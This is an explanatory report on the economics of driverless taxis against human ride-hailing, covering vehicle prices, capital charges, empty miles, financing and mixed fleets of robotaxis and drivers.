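# Driverless taxis against human drivers on cost: vehicles, wages and insurance

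## What each kind of taxi has to pay for

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver in the car. Passengers book it through an app, and it drives itself within an area that its operator has prepared. Its closest competitor is ride-hailing, in which passengers use an app such as Uber or Lyft to book a human driver, who usually drives their own car. The two services differ greatly in who pays to provide the trip, which makes their costs hard to compare.

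Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has about 4,000 to 4,500 robotaxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026). It provides more than half a million rides a week (Nusca, *What California regulators want from Waymo*, 2026). Tesla put its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, into service in Texas in September 2026. In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of that month, according to its quarterly results (Pony AI, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October, some only for testing (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026).

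### Who owns the car

In ride-hailing, the driver supplies the car, the fuel and the time. The platform finds the passenger, takes the payment and keeps a share of the fare. It can open in a new city without buying vehicles, and when demand is low, drivers go home or wait at their own expense. Much of the cost of a ride therefore never appears in the platform's accounts, because the driver pays for expenses such as worn tyres and bears the car's loss of resale value.

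A robotaxi has no driver to supply the car. The operator must buy the fleet, clean, charge, maintain and park it, and pay people to monitor it, as The Economist explained in *The trillion-dollar robotaxi race* in late 2025. These people include remote assistance staff, who respond when a car signals that it needs help.

One company does not have to bear all these costs. Waymo develops its own driving system and runs its own service, though it has begun to hand daily fleet work to firms such as Avis, the car-rental company. Tesla builds the car, writes the software and operates the service. Uber supplies the passengers and takes its robotaxis from at least six developers, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026). In the shared-fleet model that Pony.ai's finance chief described in 每经网's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026), Pony.ai supplies the robotaxi,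 a ride-hailing platform brings the riders, and a local company manages and maintains the fleet. Pony.ai collects a share of the revenue or a licence fee.

Sharing a fleet lets a developer grow without spending as much of its own money. It does not by itself make the ride cheaper, because the local company still has to earn back what it spends on cars and mechanics. A fair comparison has to add up the spending of everyone who helps provide the ride. Outsiders can rarely do that with confidence because, as 虎嗅网 points out, operators mostly do not publish how they spread depreciation, insurance, remote assistance and ground maintenance across their rides.

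### One equation for both

The same sum works for either kind of taxi:

Cost per paid mile = (capital + labour + insurance + energy and maintenance + overhead) ÷ paid miles

A paid mile is a mile driven with a paying passenger aboard. All the terms must cover the same period, normally a year. The five cost terms fall on different people:

| Cost | Ride-hailing | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | The driver buys or leases an ordinary car | The operator or a partner buys the car, its sensors and computers, and often depots and chargers |
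| Labour | The driver's time | Remote assistance staff, cleaners, technicians and depot crews |
| Insurance | The driver and the platform each pay part | The operator or its fleet partner pays |
| Energy and maintenance | The driver pays | The operator or its fleet partner pays |
| Overhead | The platform's app, customer support and marketing | An app and customer support, plus mapping, city launches and research |

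Lux Research's *The Economics of Robotaxis* (2022) used much the same items: the vehicle with its self-driving equipment, charging (chargers and electricity), maintenance, insurance and remote operation. Its prices are now old, but operators still have to pay for every item on the list.

Removing the driver has not made most robotaxi services cheaper to run, though people expect the saving to come from labour. Human drivers account for an estimated 50 to 70% of the cost of a traditional ride-hailing service, according to The Economist.

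The Economist does not say who made that estimate, and the figure could mean either everything the driver receives, part of which goes on the car, fuel and insurance, or what the driver has left after those expenses. Persuasion's *Human Drivers Are Becoming Obsolete*, an opinion piece, puts the driver's take-home share at roughly half of the fare after expenses, but acknowledges that the share is hard to determine because drivers pay some of the costs themselves. Removing the driver saves only the take-home part, since somebody must still buy and insure the car.

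When General Motors owned the robotaxi developer Cruise, it argued that robotaxis would become so cheap that nearly everyone would travel in them. Business Insider reported the company's figures: ride-hailing cost about $3 a mile, most of it for the driver, and removing the driver would cut the cost to about $1. Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez disagreed. They estimated that a robotaxi in San Francisco would cost three times as much per mile as owning an older car. Because they compared robotaxis with private cars, a robotaxi could still be cheaper than a human-driven taxi even if their estimate is right. But their estimate weakens the case for the mass market that General Motors needed to spread its costs.

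### Miles, paid miles and fares

An empty mile is one driven without a passenger, whether to a pickup, a depot or a place to wait. It wears down the battery, the tyres and the car just as a paid mile does, and it also requires support staff. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), Hubbard found that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, although the share of empty driving rose sharply between them.

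Cost per paid mile is cost per mile divided by the share of miles that earn a fare. A car that costs $1.00 per mile to drive, with 60% of its miles paid, costs $1.67 per paid mile. The share can change quickly. Hubbard, working from state regulator data, reports that 41.1% of Waymo's California miles had no rider aboard in the second quarter and 47.9% in the third. If each mile cost the same to drive in both quarters, the change raised the cost of a paid mile by 13%.

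Human drivers also cover empty miles. A ride-hailing driver who crosses town to reach a passenger absorbs much of the cost as poorly paid time, while a robotaxi operator pays for those miles itself.

Published figures do not always make clear whether they count every mile driven or only the miles passengers pay for. McKinsey's *Getting on board with shared autonomous mobility*, for instance, puts the cost of a shared self-driving car in a typical American city at $8.20 per vehicle mile, which counts every mile driven. With 60% of miles paid, that becomes $13.67 per paid mile. Comparing the $8.20 with a ride-hailing fare, which passengers pay only for the miles they ride, makes the robotaxi look much cheaper than McKinsey's estimate implies.

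The fare is what the passenger pays, and a company with patient investors can hold it below cost for years. Sacra, an investment research site, estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year in February 2026. Waymo was then giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week, according to FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*, so the average ride brought in at most about $17. Neither figure measures what a ride cost Waymo to provide. The Economist reported that all robotaxi services were losing money in late 2025, so fares at that time were lower than the full cost of the trips.

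### Full cost and running cost

Two correct cost figures for the same robotaxi can be very different because they include different expenses. Full cost is everything the operator spends, including research, city launches and overheads, divided by miles. Running cost is the cost of operating one more vehicle in a city the operator already serves. It includes the annual capital charge, which is the fixed yearly sum that repays the vehicle's price with interest over its working life. It excludes the pay of the engineers who wrote the software, because the company would have to pay them with or without the extra vehicle.

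Launching in a new city can create a wide gap between the full cost per mile and the running cost of one more car. BCG's *Here at Last* estimates that a launch takes up to two years and costs roughly $15 million to $30 million. If an operator then runs 100 cars there for five years, each driving 60,000 miles a year, the launch adds between 50 cents and $1.00 to the full cost of every mile. With 1,000 cars, it adds 5 to 10 cents. The launch doesn't affect the running cost of one more car in either case, because that money has already been spent.

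Waymo has fleets at both ends of that range. Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco but only about 100 in Dallas and a little over 50 in Orlando, as reported in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). Waymo's full-cost average will look poor as long as it keeps opening cities, even if its oldest markets are doing well.

McKinsey divides its $8.20 a mile into $1.64 for the vehicle, $4.14 for local operations and $2.40 for global deployment, which covers central items such as launch management teams. Local operations combines fleet management, which continues for as long as the cars run, with mapping and validation, which an operator does mainly when it enters a city. Because the two aren't separated, McKinsey's figures only show that the running cost must be between $1.64 and $5.78 a mile, a range too wide to support many conclusions.

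Pony.ai shows the same gap inside one company. Its robotaxis reached a profit per vehicle first in Guangzhou and then in Shenzhen, but that profit does not cover central research, the early months in new cities or expansion abroad, as 潮涌AI explained in *小马智行* (2026). For the third quarter of 2026, the company reported revenue of $44.6 million, including its driverless trucks, and an operating loss of $68.7 million. An extra car in Guangzhou may well pay for itself while the company as a whole loses money, though profit per vehicle is not a standard accounting measure and a company has some freedom in what it counts.

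Which measure to use depends on the decision. An operator choosing whether to add 50 cars in a city it already serves should use running cost. Full cost is the better measure for judging whether the business will ever repay its investors, or whether driverless rides can stay cheap once the subsidy ends.

### An illustrative case

Operators don't publish enough data to fill in the equation from real accounts, so the calculations below use one illustrative case. Its figures are assumed round numbers and don't describe any particular company.

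| Assumption | Robotaxi | Ride-hailing driver's car |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the vehicle | $120,000 | $35,000 |
| Working life | 5 years, no resale value | 5 years, no resale value |
| Interest rate | 8% | 8% |
| Miles a year | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Service hours a year | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of miles paid | 60% | 60% |
| Paid miles a year | 36,000 | 24,000 |
| Driver's earnings | None | $25 an hour, before car costs |

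Both cars average 20 miles an hour. The driver works the equivalent of 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, while the robotaxi is in service for an average of a little over eight hours a day over the year. Both have the same share of paid miles, so that better or worse dispatching doesn't obscure the effect of prices and wages.

Some of these assumptions favor the robotaxi. Its assumed price is below the $130,000 to $200,000 that The Economist gave for Waymo's cars in late 2025. Writing the driver's car down to nothing slightly overstates its cost, since an ordinary car with 200,000 miles on it can still be sold.

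The 60,000 miles a year assumed for the robotaxi is reasonable compared with Waymo's mileage, though the assumed 36,000 paid miles is somewhat generous. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, by Hubbard's figures, and the Bloomberg estimates put at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. At that rate, each car would drive at most about 63,000 miles a year, about 33,000 of them with a rider. Waymo's national totals suggest higher mileage. FutureSearch gives a figure of 6 million driverless miles a week in late November, which would be roughly 70,000 to 78,000 miles a year for each of 4,000 to 4,500 cars, or less if the fleet had grown since October.

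At $25 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, a human driver earns $50,000, which is $1.25 for every mile driven and $2.08 for every paid mile. That money has to pay for the driver's time, the car, the fuel and the driver's share of the insurance, so adding the price of the car would count it twice. The platform's own costs are extra.

Over five years those earnings reach $250,000. The robotaxi costs $85,000 more to buy than the driver's car, before interest. Even after subtracting the driver's car expenses from the $250,000, the price gap alone seems too small to cancel the saving. This suggests that robotaxis are expensive largely because of the other terms in the equation and the number of paid miles they are divided by.

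## How the price of the vehicle becomes a cost per mile

The annual capital charge spreads a vehicle's price over its working life and adds interest, since the operator either borrowed the money or could have invested it elsewhere:

Annual capital charge = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

P is the price of the vehicle, r is the yearly interest rate and n is the working life in years. The formula gives the yearly payment for which n equal payments are together worth P on the day of purchase. At 8% interest, a payment due in one year is worth its amount divided by 1.08 on that day, and one due in two years is worth its amount divided by 1.08 twice. Setting the sum of all n values equal to P and solving for the payment gives the formula.

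At 8% interest over a five-year life, the annual charge is 25.05% of the vehicle's price, so the illustrative $120,000 robotaxi costs $30,055 a year. Interest makes up $9,600 of that in the first year and about $2,200 in the fifth, and the rest repays the price. The robotaxi drives 60,000 miles a year, 36,000 of them paid, so the charge is $0.50 a mile, or $0.83 per paid mile.

The driver's $35,000 car costs $8,766 a year on the same terms, or $0.22 a mile and $0.37 a paid mile. The $85,000 price gap becomes a gap of $0.47 per paid mile, partly because the robotaxi covers more miles. The $0.47 gap is less than a quarter of the $2.08 per paid mile the driver earns in the same example.

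### Price, life and interest

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the robotaxi at 60,000 miles a year, 60% of them paid.

| Assumption changed | Annual charge | Per mile | Per paid mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($120,000, 5 years, 8%) | $30,055 | $0.50 | $0.83 |
| Price $60,000 | $15,027 | $0.25 | $0.42 |
| Price $200,000 | $50,091 | $0.83 | $1.39 |
| Life 3 years | $46,564 | $0.78 | $1.29 |
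| Life 8 years | $20,882 | $0.35 | $0.58 |
| Interest 5% | $27,717 | $0.46 | $0.77 |
| Interest 12% | $33,289 | $0.55 | $0.92 |

The charge per paid mile rises in proportion to the car's price, by 7 cents for every $10,000. The car's working life matters almost as much, and shortening it by two years raises the charge more than extending it by three years lowers it. The interest rate matters least because the operator repays the debt in five years. Raising the rate from 8% to 12% increases the charge by only 11%.

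All these figures assume the car is worth nothing at the end. If the operator can sell it for S, the annual charge falls by S × r / ((1 + r)^n − 1), the amount that would grow to S by the date of sale if set aside every year at rate r. A resale value of $20,000 would take $3,409 a year off the robotaxi's charge, or about 9 cents per paid mile.

### When years run out before miles

A car's working life can end because its parts wear out, which depends mainly on miles driven. A robotaxi's working life can also end because its sensors and computers become obsolete. For instance, the developer may stop writing software for an old computer on a certain date, regardless of how little the car has driven.

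Suppose the $120,000 robotaxi could last either five years or 300,000 miles. At 60,000 miles a year the two limits coincide. At any other mileage they give different costs per mile:

| Miles a year | If the car lasts 5 years | If the car lasts 300,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $1.50 | $0.70 (15 years) |
| 30,000 | $1.00 | $0.60 (10 years) |
| 60,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 (5 years) |
| 100,000 | $0.30 | $0.47 (3 years) |

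When obsolescence limits a vehicle's life, halving its annual mileage doubles the cost per mile, because the same payments cover half as many miles. If wear is the limit, the vehicle can still drive the unused miles in later years, so the operator pays only extra interest and the cost per mile rises by 19%.

A real robotaxi is subject to both limits, and whichever it reaches first determines its cost, so the higher figure in each row applies. Low mileage therefore adds more to the cost per mile than high mileage saves. Driving 100,000 miles a year instead of 60,000 saves only 3 cents a mile, because the car wears out sooner. Driving 30,000, perhaps because the car spends much of the day waiting for passengers, adds 50 cents a mile.

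An ordinary car has no self-driving computer to go out of date, so it can stay in use for more years if it is driven less. If the driver in the example halved their hours and the car lasted ten years instead of five, its capital charge would rise from 22 to 26 cents a mile. Part-time work therefore adds much less to the cost per mile of a human driver's car than to that of a robotaxi.

Replacing the electronics could remove much of that disadvantage. If the operator of the robotaxi that drives 30,000 miles a year fits a new $20,000 set of sensors and computers after five years and keeps the car for ten, the capital charge falls from $1.00 to about 66 cents a mile, not counting the labour of fitting the equipment. The latest version of Waymo's equipment has modular sensors that technicians can swap to suit the local climate, according to Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen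 Driver, targets 1M weekly rides*. It is less certain that refitting whole cars will pay, since a new computer may need different wiring, cooling and sensor positions.

Waymo's history gives some idea of how fast the equipment ages. Its main robotaxi since 2020 has been the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric car launched in 2018. *Waymo Is Far From Done With The Jaguar I-Pace* (Levin, 2025) reported that Waymo had 1,500 of them in May 2025 and planned to add 2,000 more through 2026. By then Waymo had unveiled a cheaper successor to the Jaguar's driving equipment. A Jaguar that enters service in 2026 and works for five years would be carrying passengers in 2031 with a system designed more than a decade earlier. Waymo evidently expects the old equipment to remain useful for some time, though its plans do not show how long each car lasts.

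### What robotaxis cost in 2026

Nobody publishes an audited price for a working robotaxi. The available figures are companies' own statements, analysts' estimates and targets, and they don't all include the same items.

Estimates of the cost of Waymo's Jaguar range from $130,000 to $200,000 (see the previous section). The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates about $200,000, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* puts it at about $175,000.

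Waymo is replacing the Jaguar with the Ojai, which the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for it. About 300 Ojais were in commercial service in August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026), so most of the fleet was still the more expensive Jaguar. Morgan Stanley estimates that an Ojai costs about $125,000. Gary Black Tracker (2026), a feed that follows the investor Gary Black, gives an estimate of $75,000.

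The difference between those two estimates comes to 35 cents per paid mile, so it matters which is closer. The Next Web puts the base vehicle at a reported $38,000 and Waymo's driving equipment at less than $20,000. Zeekr ships the vehicles to Arizona without that equipment, and the United States charges a 100% tariff on a declared value of roughly $10,000 to $20,000 each. Those items total at most $78,000, which leaves at least $47,000 of Morgan Stanley's figure unexplained. Assembly, shipping and the cost of running a factory at low volume might account for part of that. For the hardware alone, the lower estimate fits the known costs better.

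The $20,000 figure for the driving equipment is uncertain. *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (newmobility.news, 2026) attributes it to Waymo as a price already reached, while Electrek describes it as an expected cost and a target. The figure covers only the equipment, and the whole robotaxi costs at least four times as much.

Waymo has also begun to use the Hyundai Ioniq 5, an ordinary electric car, and Hyundai is reportedly looking to supply 50,000 of them. Sacra gives a target of less than $50,000 per finished vehicle under such a deal. With $20,000 of equipment, that would leave less than $30,000 for the car.

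Tesla's vehicles are much cheaper. The two-seat Cybercab went on sale by invitation in November 2026 for $29,990, plus $299 a month for the self-driving software, according to deCourville's *You Can Now Buy A Tesla Cybercab* (2026). Cabral's *Tesla invites select customers to order their own driverless Cybercab* (2026) notes that this makes it the cheapest car Tesla sells. But this is a selling price, and the production cost could be higher or lower. A company that expects to earn a subscription from every car has a reason to sell the car at a thin margin or a loss.

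Tesla began its robotaxi service with the Model Y, an ordinary family car whose cheapest American version sold for about $40,000 in late 2025.

In China, Baidu said in 2024 that its purpose-built robotaxi, the RT6, cost less than $30,000. Pony.ai said in 2025 that the driving equipment in its seventh-generation cars cost 70% less than in the previous generation, but without a starting price, that percentage can't be used in the formula. Amazon's Zoox builds cabs for its own service and does not sell them, so they have no market price.

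The last column of this table shows each vehicle price as a cost per paid mile in the illustrative case, which assumes a five-year life, 8% interest and 36,000 paid miles a year.

| Vehicle | Price | Kind of figure | Capital charge per paid mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Jaguar I-Pace | $200,000 | Analyst's estimate | $1.39 |
| Waymo Ojai, higher figure | $125,000 | Analyst's estimate | $0.87 |
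| Waymo Ojai, lower figure | $75,000 | Investor's estimate | $0.52 |
| Waymo Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Under $50,000 | Target | Under $0.35 |
| Tesla Model Y | About $40,000 | Company's selling price, 2025 | $0.28 |
| Tesla Cybercab | $29,990 | Company's selling price | $0.21 |
| Baidu RT6 | Under $30,000 | Company statement, 2024 | Under $0.21 |

The human driver's car costs $0.37 per paid mile in the same example. At their makers' prices, the Cybercab and the RT6 would cost less per paid mile because they are cheaper to buy and run longer hours. Adding the Cybercab's $299 a month brings its cost to about $0.31 per paid mile, which is still lower. Waymo's existing robotaxis are therefore expensive cars, but Tesla's and Baidu's probably are not.

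A low price helps only if the car can do the same work without more supervision. Waymo fits more hardware than Tesla, which senses the road with eight cameras alone, and The Economist credits the extra equipment with helping Waymo win over regulators. The Chinese prices apply to cars built and used in China. An operator importing one into the United States would face the tariff and the federal restrictions on Chinese software in connected vehicles.

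### What makes a robotaxi dearer than an ordinary car

Much of the high price of Waymo's Jaguar comes from the car itself. Before Waymo adds anything, the Jaguar reportedly costs $75,000 and the Ojai $38,000. Morgan Stanley expects the finished Ojai to cost $75,000 less than the finished Jaguar, and the $37,000 difference between the base cars accounts for about half of that.

Black estimates that the Ojai's base vehicle costs $40,000. Computing adds $14,000, more than the $10,000 for all the sensors (cameras, radars and lidars). Integration and shipping add another $10,000, which brings the total to $74,000.

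Lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, has become much cheaper. In 2017 a single top-of-the-range unit cost more than $75,000, according to Waymo. Fortune (2017) reported that Waymo's engineers had reduced the cost by more than 90%, which implies less than $7,500 a unit. The Economist found that American-made lidars that used to cost $100,000 sold for little more than $1,000 by late 2025.

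The newest Waymo equipment has four lidars, which at 2017 prices would have cost several times as much as the rest of the vehicle. At $1,000 each, they come to $4,000. Waymo designs its own lidars and may pay more than the market price, but there is little left to save, since halving a $4,000 lidar bill would cut the cost of a paid mile by only 1.4 cents.

Waymo has also saved money by using fewer parts. The Jaguar carries 29 cameras and five lidars, while the newer system has 13 and four. According to Waymo (2026), custom chips now do processing that used to require several components, and the new cameras perform better than the old ones despite being fewer.

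Custom chips reduce the price of each car, partly by moving some of the expense into research, which counts toward full cost but not running cost. A small fleet may not drive enough miles for the savings to cover the design work.

### Who pays for the fleet

Until October 2026, Waymo bought its cars with money from Alphabet and outside shareholders. It raised $16 billion from them in February, at a valuation of $126 billion. On October 8 it closed its first debt, a $5 billion term loan, which is a fixed sum repaid by an agreed date. The investment firms Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street led the lending, according to *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026). Waymo had first sought a little over $3 billion.

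Part of the money will pay to expand the fleet from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027, as DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). If all 16,000 new cars were Ojais, they would cost $1.2 billion at Black's figure and $2 billion at Morgan Stanley's. The loan would cover either sum and leave at least $3 billion for depots, launches and losses.

Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, the market rate to which lenders tie such loans. If the benchmark were 3.5%, Waymo would pay 8.75%, and the illustrative robotaxi would cost $30,651 a year, or 2 cents more per paid mile than at the 8% assumed here. The 5.25 points account for about 11 cents of the cost per paid mile.

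That is a high margin for a subsidiary of one of the world's most profitable companies, but the lenders are relying on Waymo. In September, Reuters relayed a report that the debt would be unrated, meaning that no credit agency had graded its risk. The credit news service Octus quoted a source who said the loan would be among the largest ever for a company with negative EBITDA (profit before interest, tax and depreciation). The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Some of those losses come from the division's other businesses, but a lender cannot count on Waymo's fares for repayment.

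Shareholders' money also has a cost, even though the company pays no interest on it. Investors in a risky young company expect a higher return than lenders do. If they want 15% a year, the $120,000 car costs $35,798 a year, or 99 cents per paid mile. Borrowing can therefore lower the real cost of a fleet even at an interest rate that would seem high for a family car loan.

#### Why resale value affects the interest rate

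A lender that finances an ordinary car can take it back and sell it if the borrower stops paying. Thousands of similar cars are sold every week, so the lender knows roughly what it will get. Its expected yearly loss is the chance of default that year multiplied by the share of the debt it cannot recover. If the chance of default is 4% and the lender recovers 70% of the debt, the expected loss is 1.2% of the debt a year. If it recovers only 10%, the expected loss is 3.6%, and it has to charge about 2.4 percentage points more interest to earn the same return.

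Robotaxis are closer to the second case. A buyer needs the developer's software, maps and permission to operate, and without them most of the added equipment is useless. A Jaguar still has a steering wheel and could return to ordinary use as an ageing electric car. The Ojai's wheel is removable. A Cybercab has no wheel or pedals, and deCourville reports that it can drive only in essentially the same areas as Tesla's own robotaxis, so a lender in another state would struggle to sell one locally.

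Defaults would also tend to come when the cars were hard to sell. California suspended Cruise's permit after an accident in 2023, and General Motors later closed the service. A lender with a claim on Cruise's cars would have had to sell hundreds of them at once, just as regulators lost trust in their driving system.

Tesla's sales of the Cybercab to private buyers could eventually create a second-hand market with visible prices. Lenders could then use those prices to estimate resale value, which would reduce the capital charge both directly and through a lower interest rate. The first deliveries are due in December 2026 in a few Texas cities, so it will be several years before anyone knows what a five-year-old Cybercab is worth.

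#### Partners that own the cars

When a partner buys the cars, as in Pony.ai's shared fleets, the capital charge falls only if the partner can borrow more cheaply than the developer or resell the cars for more. A partner borrowing at 6% would pay $28,488 a year for the $120,000 car, about 6 cents less per paid mile than an operator paying 8.75%.

However, the partner takes on a risk it does not control, because the developer decides how long to support the software. In return, the partner could ask for a larger share of the fares or a promise that the developer will buy the cars back at a set price. Such a promise would reassure the partner's bank but return the resale risk to the developer.

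### Rosenthal's calculation of 2023

*Robotaxi Economics* (2023), a post on David Rosenthal's blog DSHR, used the capital charge to compare Cruise's cars with Uber drivers. It appeared shortly after California suspended Cruise, when pessimism about robotaxis was widespread. The New York Times had reported that a Cruise car cost $150,000 to $200,000 and that Waymo's were worth as much as $200,000. Rosenthal assumed a price of $150,000, a five-year life and 7% interest, and calculated a charge of around $32,000 a year, or about $90 a day.

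The formula gives $36,584 a year, or about $100 a day. Rosenthal doesn't show his working, but his answer is closer to the roughly $31,500 that a six-year life would give.

He compared the $90 with the $144 that an Uber driver would earn in an eight-hour day after expenses, and concluded that the robotaxi was $54 a day cheaper before staff costs. Correcting the capital charge reduces that saving to $44. If the car cost $200,000, the top of the reported range, the saving would be about $10.

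However, Rosenthal had already deducted the driver's expenses, including depreciation of the driver's own car, from the $144. If the two vehicles cost the same to fuel, insure and repair, the robotaxi's lead is larger than he calculated by the amount of that depreciation, because the robotaxi's capital charge replaces it.

Neither correction changes Rosenthal's conclusion that Cruise was losing money, which rested on its 1.5 support workers per car. He estimated that these workers, at the driver's pay, added $216 a day, more than twice the capital charge. The vehicle price is the most outdated part of his calculation. At 7% over five years, an Ojai would cost between $50 and $84 a day, depending on which price estimate is right.

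## Idle hours, empty miles and rush-hour demand

The capital charge on the illustrative $120,000 robotaxi is about $82 a day. The operator owes this whether the car carries passengers for twelve hours or sits in a depot, so the cost of a ride depends on how steady demand is. In *Shared Roadways*, a paper for the Eno Center for Transportation, Truslow and Higgins (2026) say that demand jumps at commuting times, on weekend nights, in bad weather and around special events. An operator with enough cars for the busiest hour therefore has more than it needs at nearly all other times.

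A ride-hailing platform handles the same peak by raising fares and pay, which brings more drivers online. When they log off after the rush, the drivers, rather than the platform, bear the cost of their cars. Many would own a car anyway for errands and family trips, so even a comparison that counts everyone's spending should attribute only part of the cost of those cars to rush-hour service.

### When one more robotaxi pays for itself

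Suppose a company can serve riders either with a robotaxi it owns or with a human driver it pays by the hour. An extra robotaxi is worth buying if

Hours needed per year × saving per hour ≥ annual capital charge

An extra robotaxi has to replace a driver for a minimum number of hours a year to cover its capital charge. That minimum is the annual capital charge divided by the saving per hour, which is the driver's hourly pay minus the robotaxi's hourly expenses other than the capital charge. With a charge of $30,055 and a saving of $25 an hour, the car has to replace a driver for about 1,200 hours a year, or 3.3 hours a day.

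A car needed only for a two-hour daily peak works 730 hours a year and saves $18,250, which is $11,805 less than it needs to save. A car used in both weekday rush hours, from 7 to 9 in the morning and 4 to 6 in the afternoon, works 1,040 hours a year and saves $26,000, which is still not quite enough.

The $25 overstates the saving from a robotaxi, because it is everything the driver earns per hour in the illustrative case and leaves out the robotaxi's electricity, cleaning, insurance and remote assistance. Assuming these cost 40 cents a mile, they come to $8 an hour at 20 miles an hour. The saving then falls to $17 and the minimum rises to 4.8 hours a day. However, drivers cost more at busy times. If the company had to pay them more than about $49 an hour during the two-hour peak, the extra robotaxi would pay for itself even with the $8 of expenses.

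The price of the car matters just as much. The table applies the rule to some prices from the previous section, with a five-year life and 8% interest.

| Robotaxi | Annual charge | Hours a day needed, saving $25 an hour | Hours a day needed, saving $17 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Jaguar, $200,000 | $50,091 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Illustrative car, $120,000 | $30,055 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Waymo Ojai, lower estimate, $75,000 | $18,784 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
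| Tesla Cybercab, $29,990 plus software subscription | $11,099 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A Cybercab that could do the same work would pass the two-hour test at either saving, so the argument against buying robotaxis for the rush hour applies only to expensive ones.

#### Why a mixed fleet can be cheapest

Some robotaxis in a fleet can work most of the day, while others are needed only at the peak. A city might need 1,000 cars for two hours a day, 600 for eight hours and 100 for the remaining fourteen. If drivers are paid $25 an hour, replacing them all with 1,000 robotaxis would save $122,658 a day after capital charges. Buying only 600 robotaxis and hiring 400 drivers for the two busiest hours would save $135,595, because the other 400 robotaxis would cost $32,937 a day in capital charges and avoid only $20,000 in pay.

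With Cybercabs, the last 400 cars would cost about $12,200 a day, and the company would do better to buy all 1,000.

Truslow and Higgins recommend the same division of labour, with robotaxis providing the "baseload" and human drivers the rest. The term comes from electricity supply, where some power stations run constantly and others start up only for peaks in demand.

The example assumes that 400 drivers will turn up for two hours' work at the usual pay. That may be optimistic once robotaxis have taken the steady daytime rides, because drivers who need a full day's income could leave. The platform would then have to pay the remaining drivers more per hour, which would increase the saving from each extra robotaxi and raise the best number of robotaxis above 600.

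### What the formal models find

*Ride-Sharing Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Wei, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of platforms that use both human drivers and robotaxis. It models a city as a set of places, all the same distance apart, where riders appear at a constant rate. The platform sets the fare and the driver's pay at each place. Drivers join only if they expect to earn at least as much as they could elsewhere, and they have a fixed chance of stopping work after each ride. A robotaxi costs the platform a fixed amount per period and never stops working. When a human driver and a robotaxi are both available, the human gets the ride.

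The authors then solved an example with a centre and two suburbs, each with the same number of potential riders. Everyone in the suburbs wants to go to the centre, and riders in the centre split evenly between the suburbs, so more people want to travel in than out. With a 30% chance of a driver stopping after each ride, the most profitable choice depended on the robotaxi's cost as a share of a driver's cost for the same time:

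- Below about 85%, the platform used only robotaxis.
- Between 85% and 93%, it used both.
- Above 93%, it used only drivers.

The platform therefore turned down robotaxis that were up to 7% cheaper than drivers.

The sequel, *Mixed Autonomy in Ride-Sharing Networks* (Wei, Pedarsani and Coogan, 2019), found the same pattern in a wider family of cities and derived formulas for the thresholds. In one example, with a 20% chance of stopping, the platform used only robotaxis if they cost up to 90.5% as much as drivers, only drivers if robotaxis cost 91.8% or more, and a mixture in between. With a 5% chance of stopping, the platform switched from robotaxis to drivers at 97.6%, and a mixture was never best.

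The reason is that travel between places is uneven. A driver who finishes in the centre may stop work there, at no further cost to the platform. A robotaxi stays in service, so the platform has to pay to move it to where riders are waiting. When demand runs mostly one way, the platform can avoid the cost of that empty trip by using human drivers.

Some of that advantage comes from leaving out the drivers' costs. A real driver who logs off downtown still has to spend time getting home and pay for the fuel. Using drivers saves the platform money, but the ride may not be cheaper once the driver's costs are included.

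Demand is constant over time in both papers' models, so neither includes a rush hour. Each robotaxi also costs a fixed amount per period, however the platform uses it. The models give a separate reason to keep some drivers, which would apply even in a city where demand was the same all day.

#### Who controls the app

Lian and van Ryzin (2025) come closer to the problem of peak demand in *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing*. In their model, total demand is uncertain, the robotaxi fleet is fixed and the pool of drivers is flexible. Dispatching becomes more efficient as a platform grows, because a dense network has a free car near most riders. They compared four markets, in which robotaxis and drivers either shared one platform or used separate ones, and either a monopoly or competing suppliers owned the robotaxis.

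Cheaper robotaxis did not always lower fares in the cases Lian and van Ryzin considered. When robotaxis and drivers used separate platforms, a monopoly supplied the robotaxis, and drivers responded strongly to pay, fares were higher than in a market with no robotaxis. Truslow and Higgins explain that a separate robotaxi app draws riders away from the drivers' platform, so drivers leave and fares there rise. Only a shared platform guaranteed lower fares in every case, and competition between robotaxi suppliers always lowered them further. These results are about what passengers pay, and a monopoly operator's own costs could fall while its fares rose.

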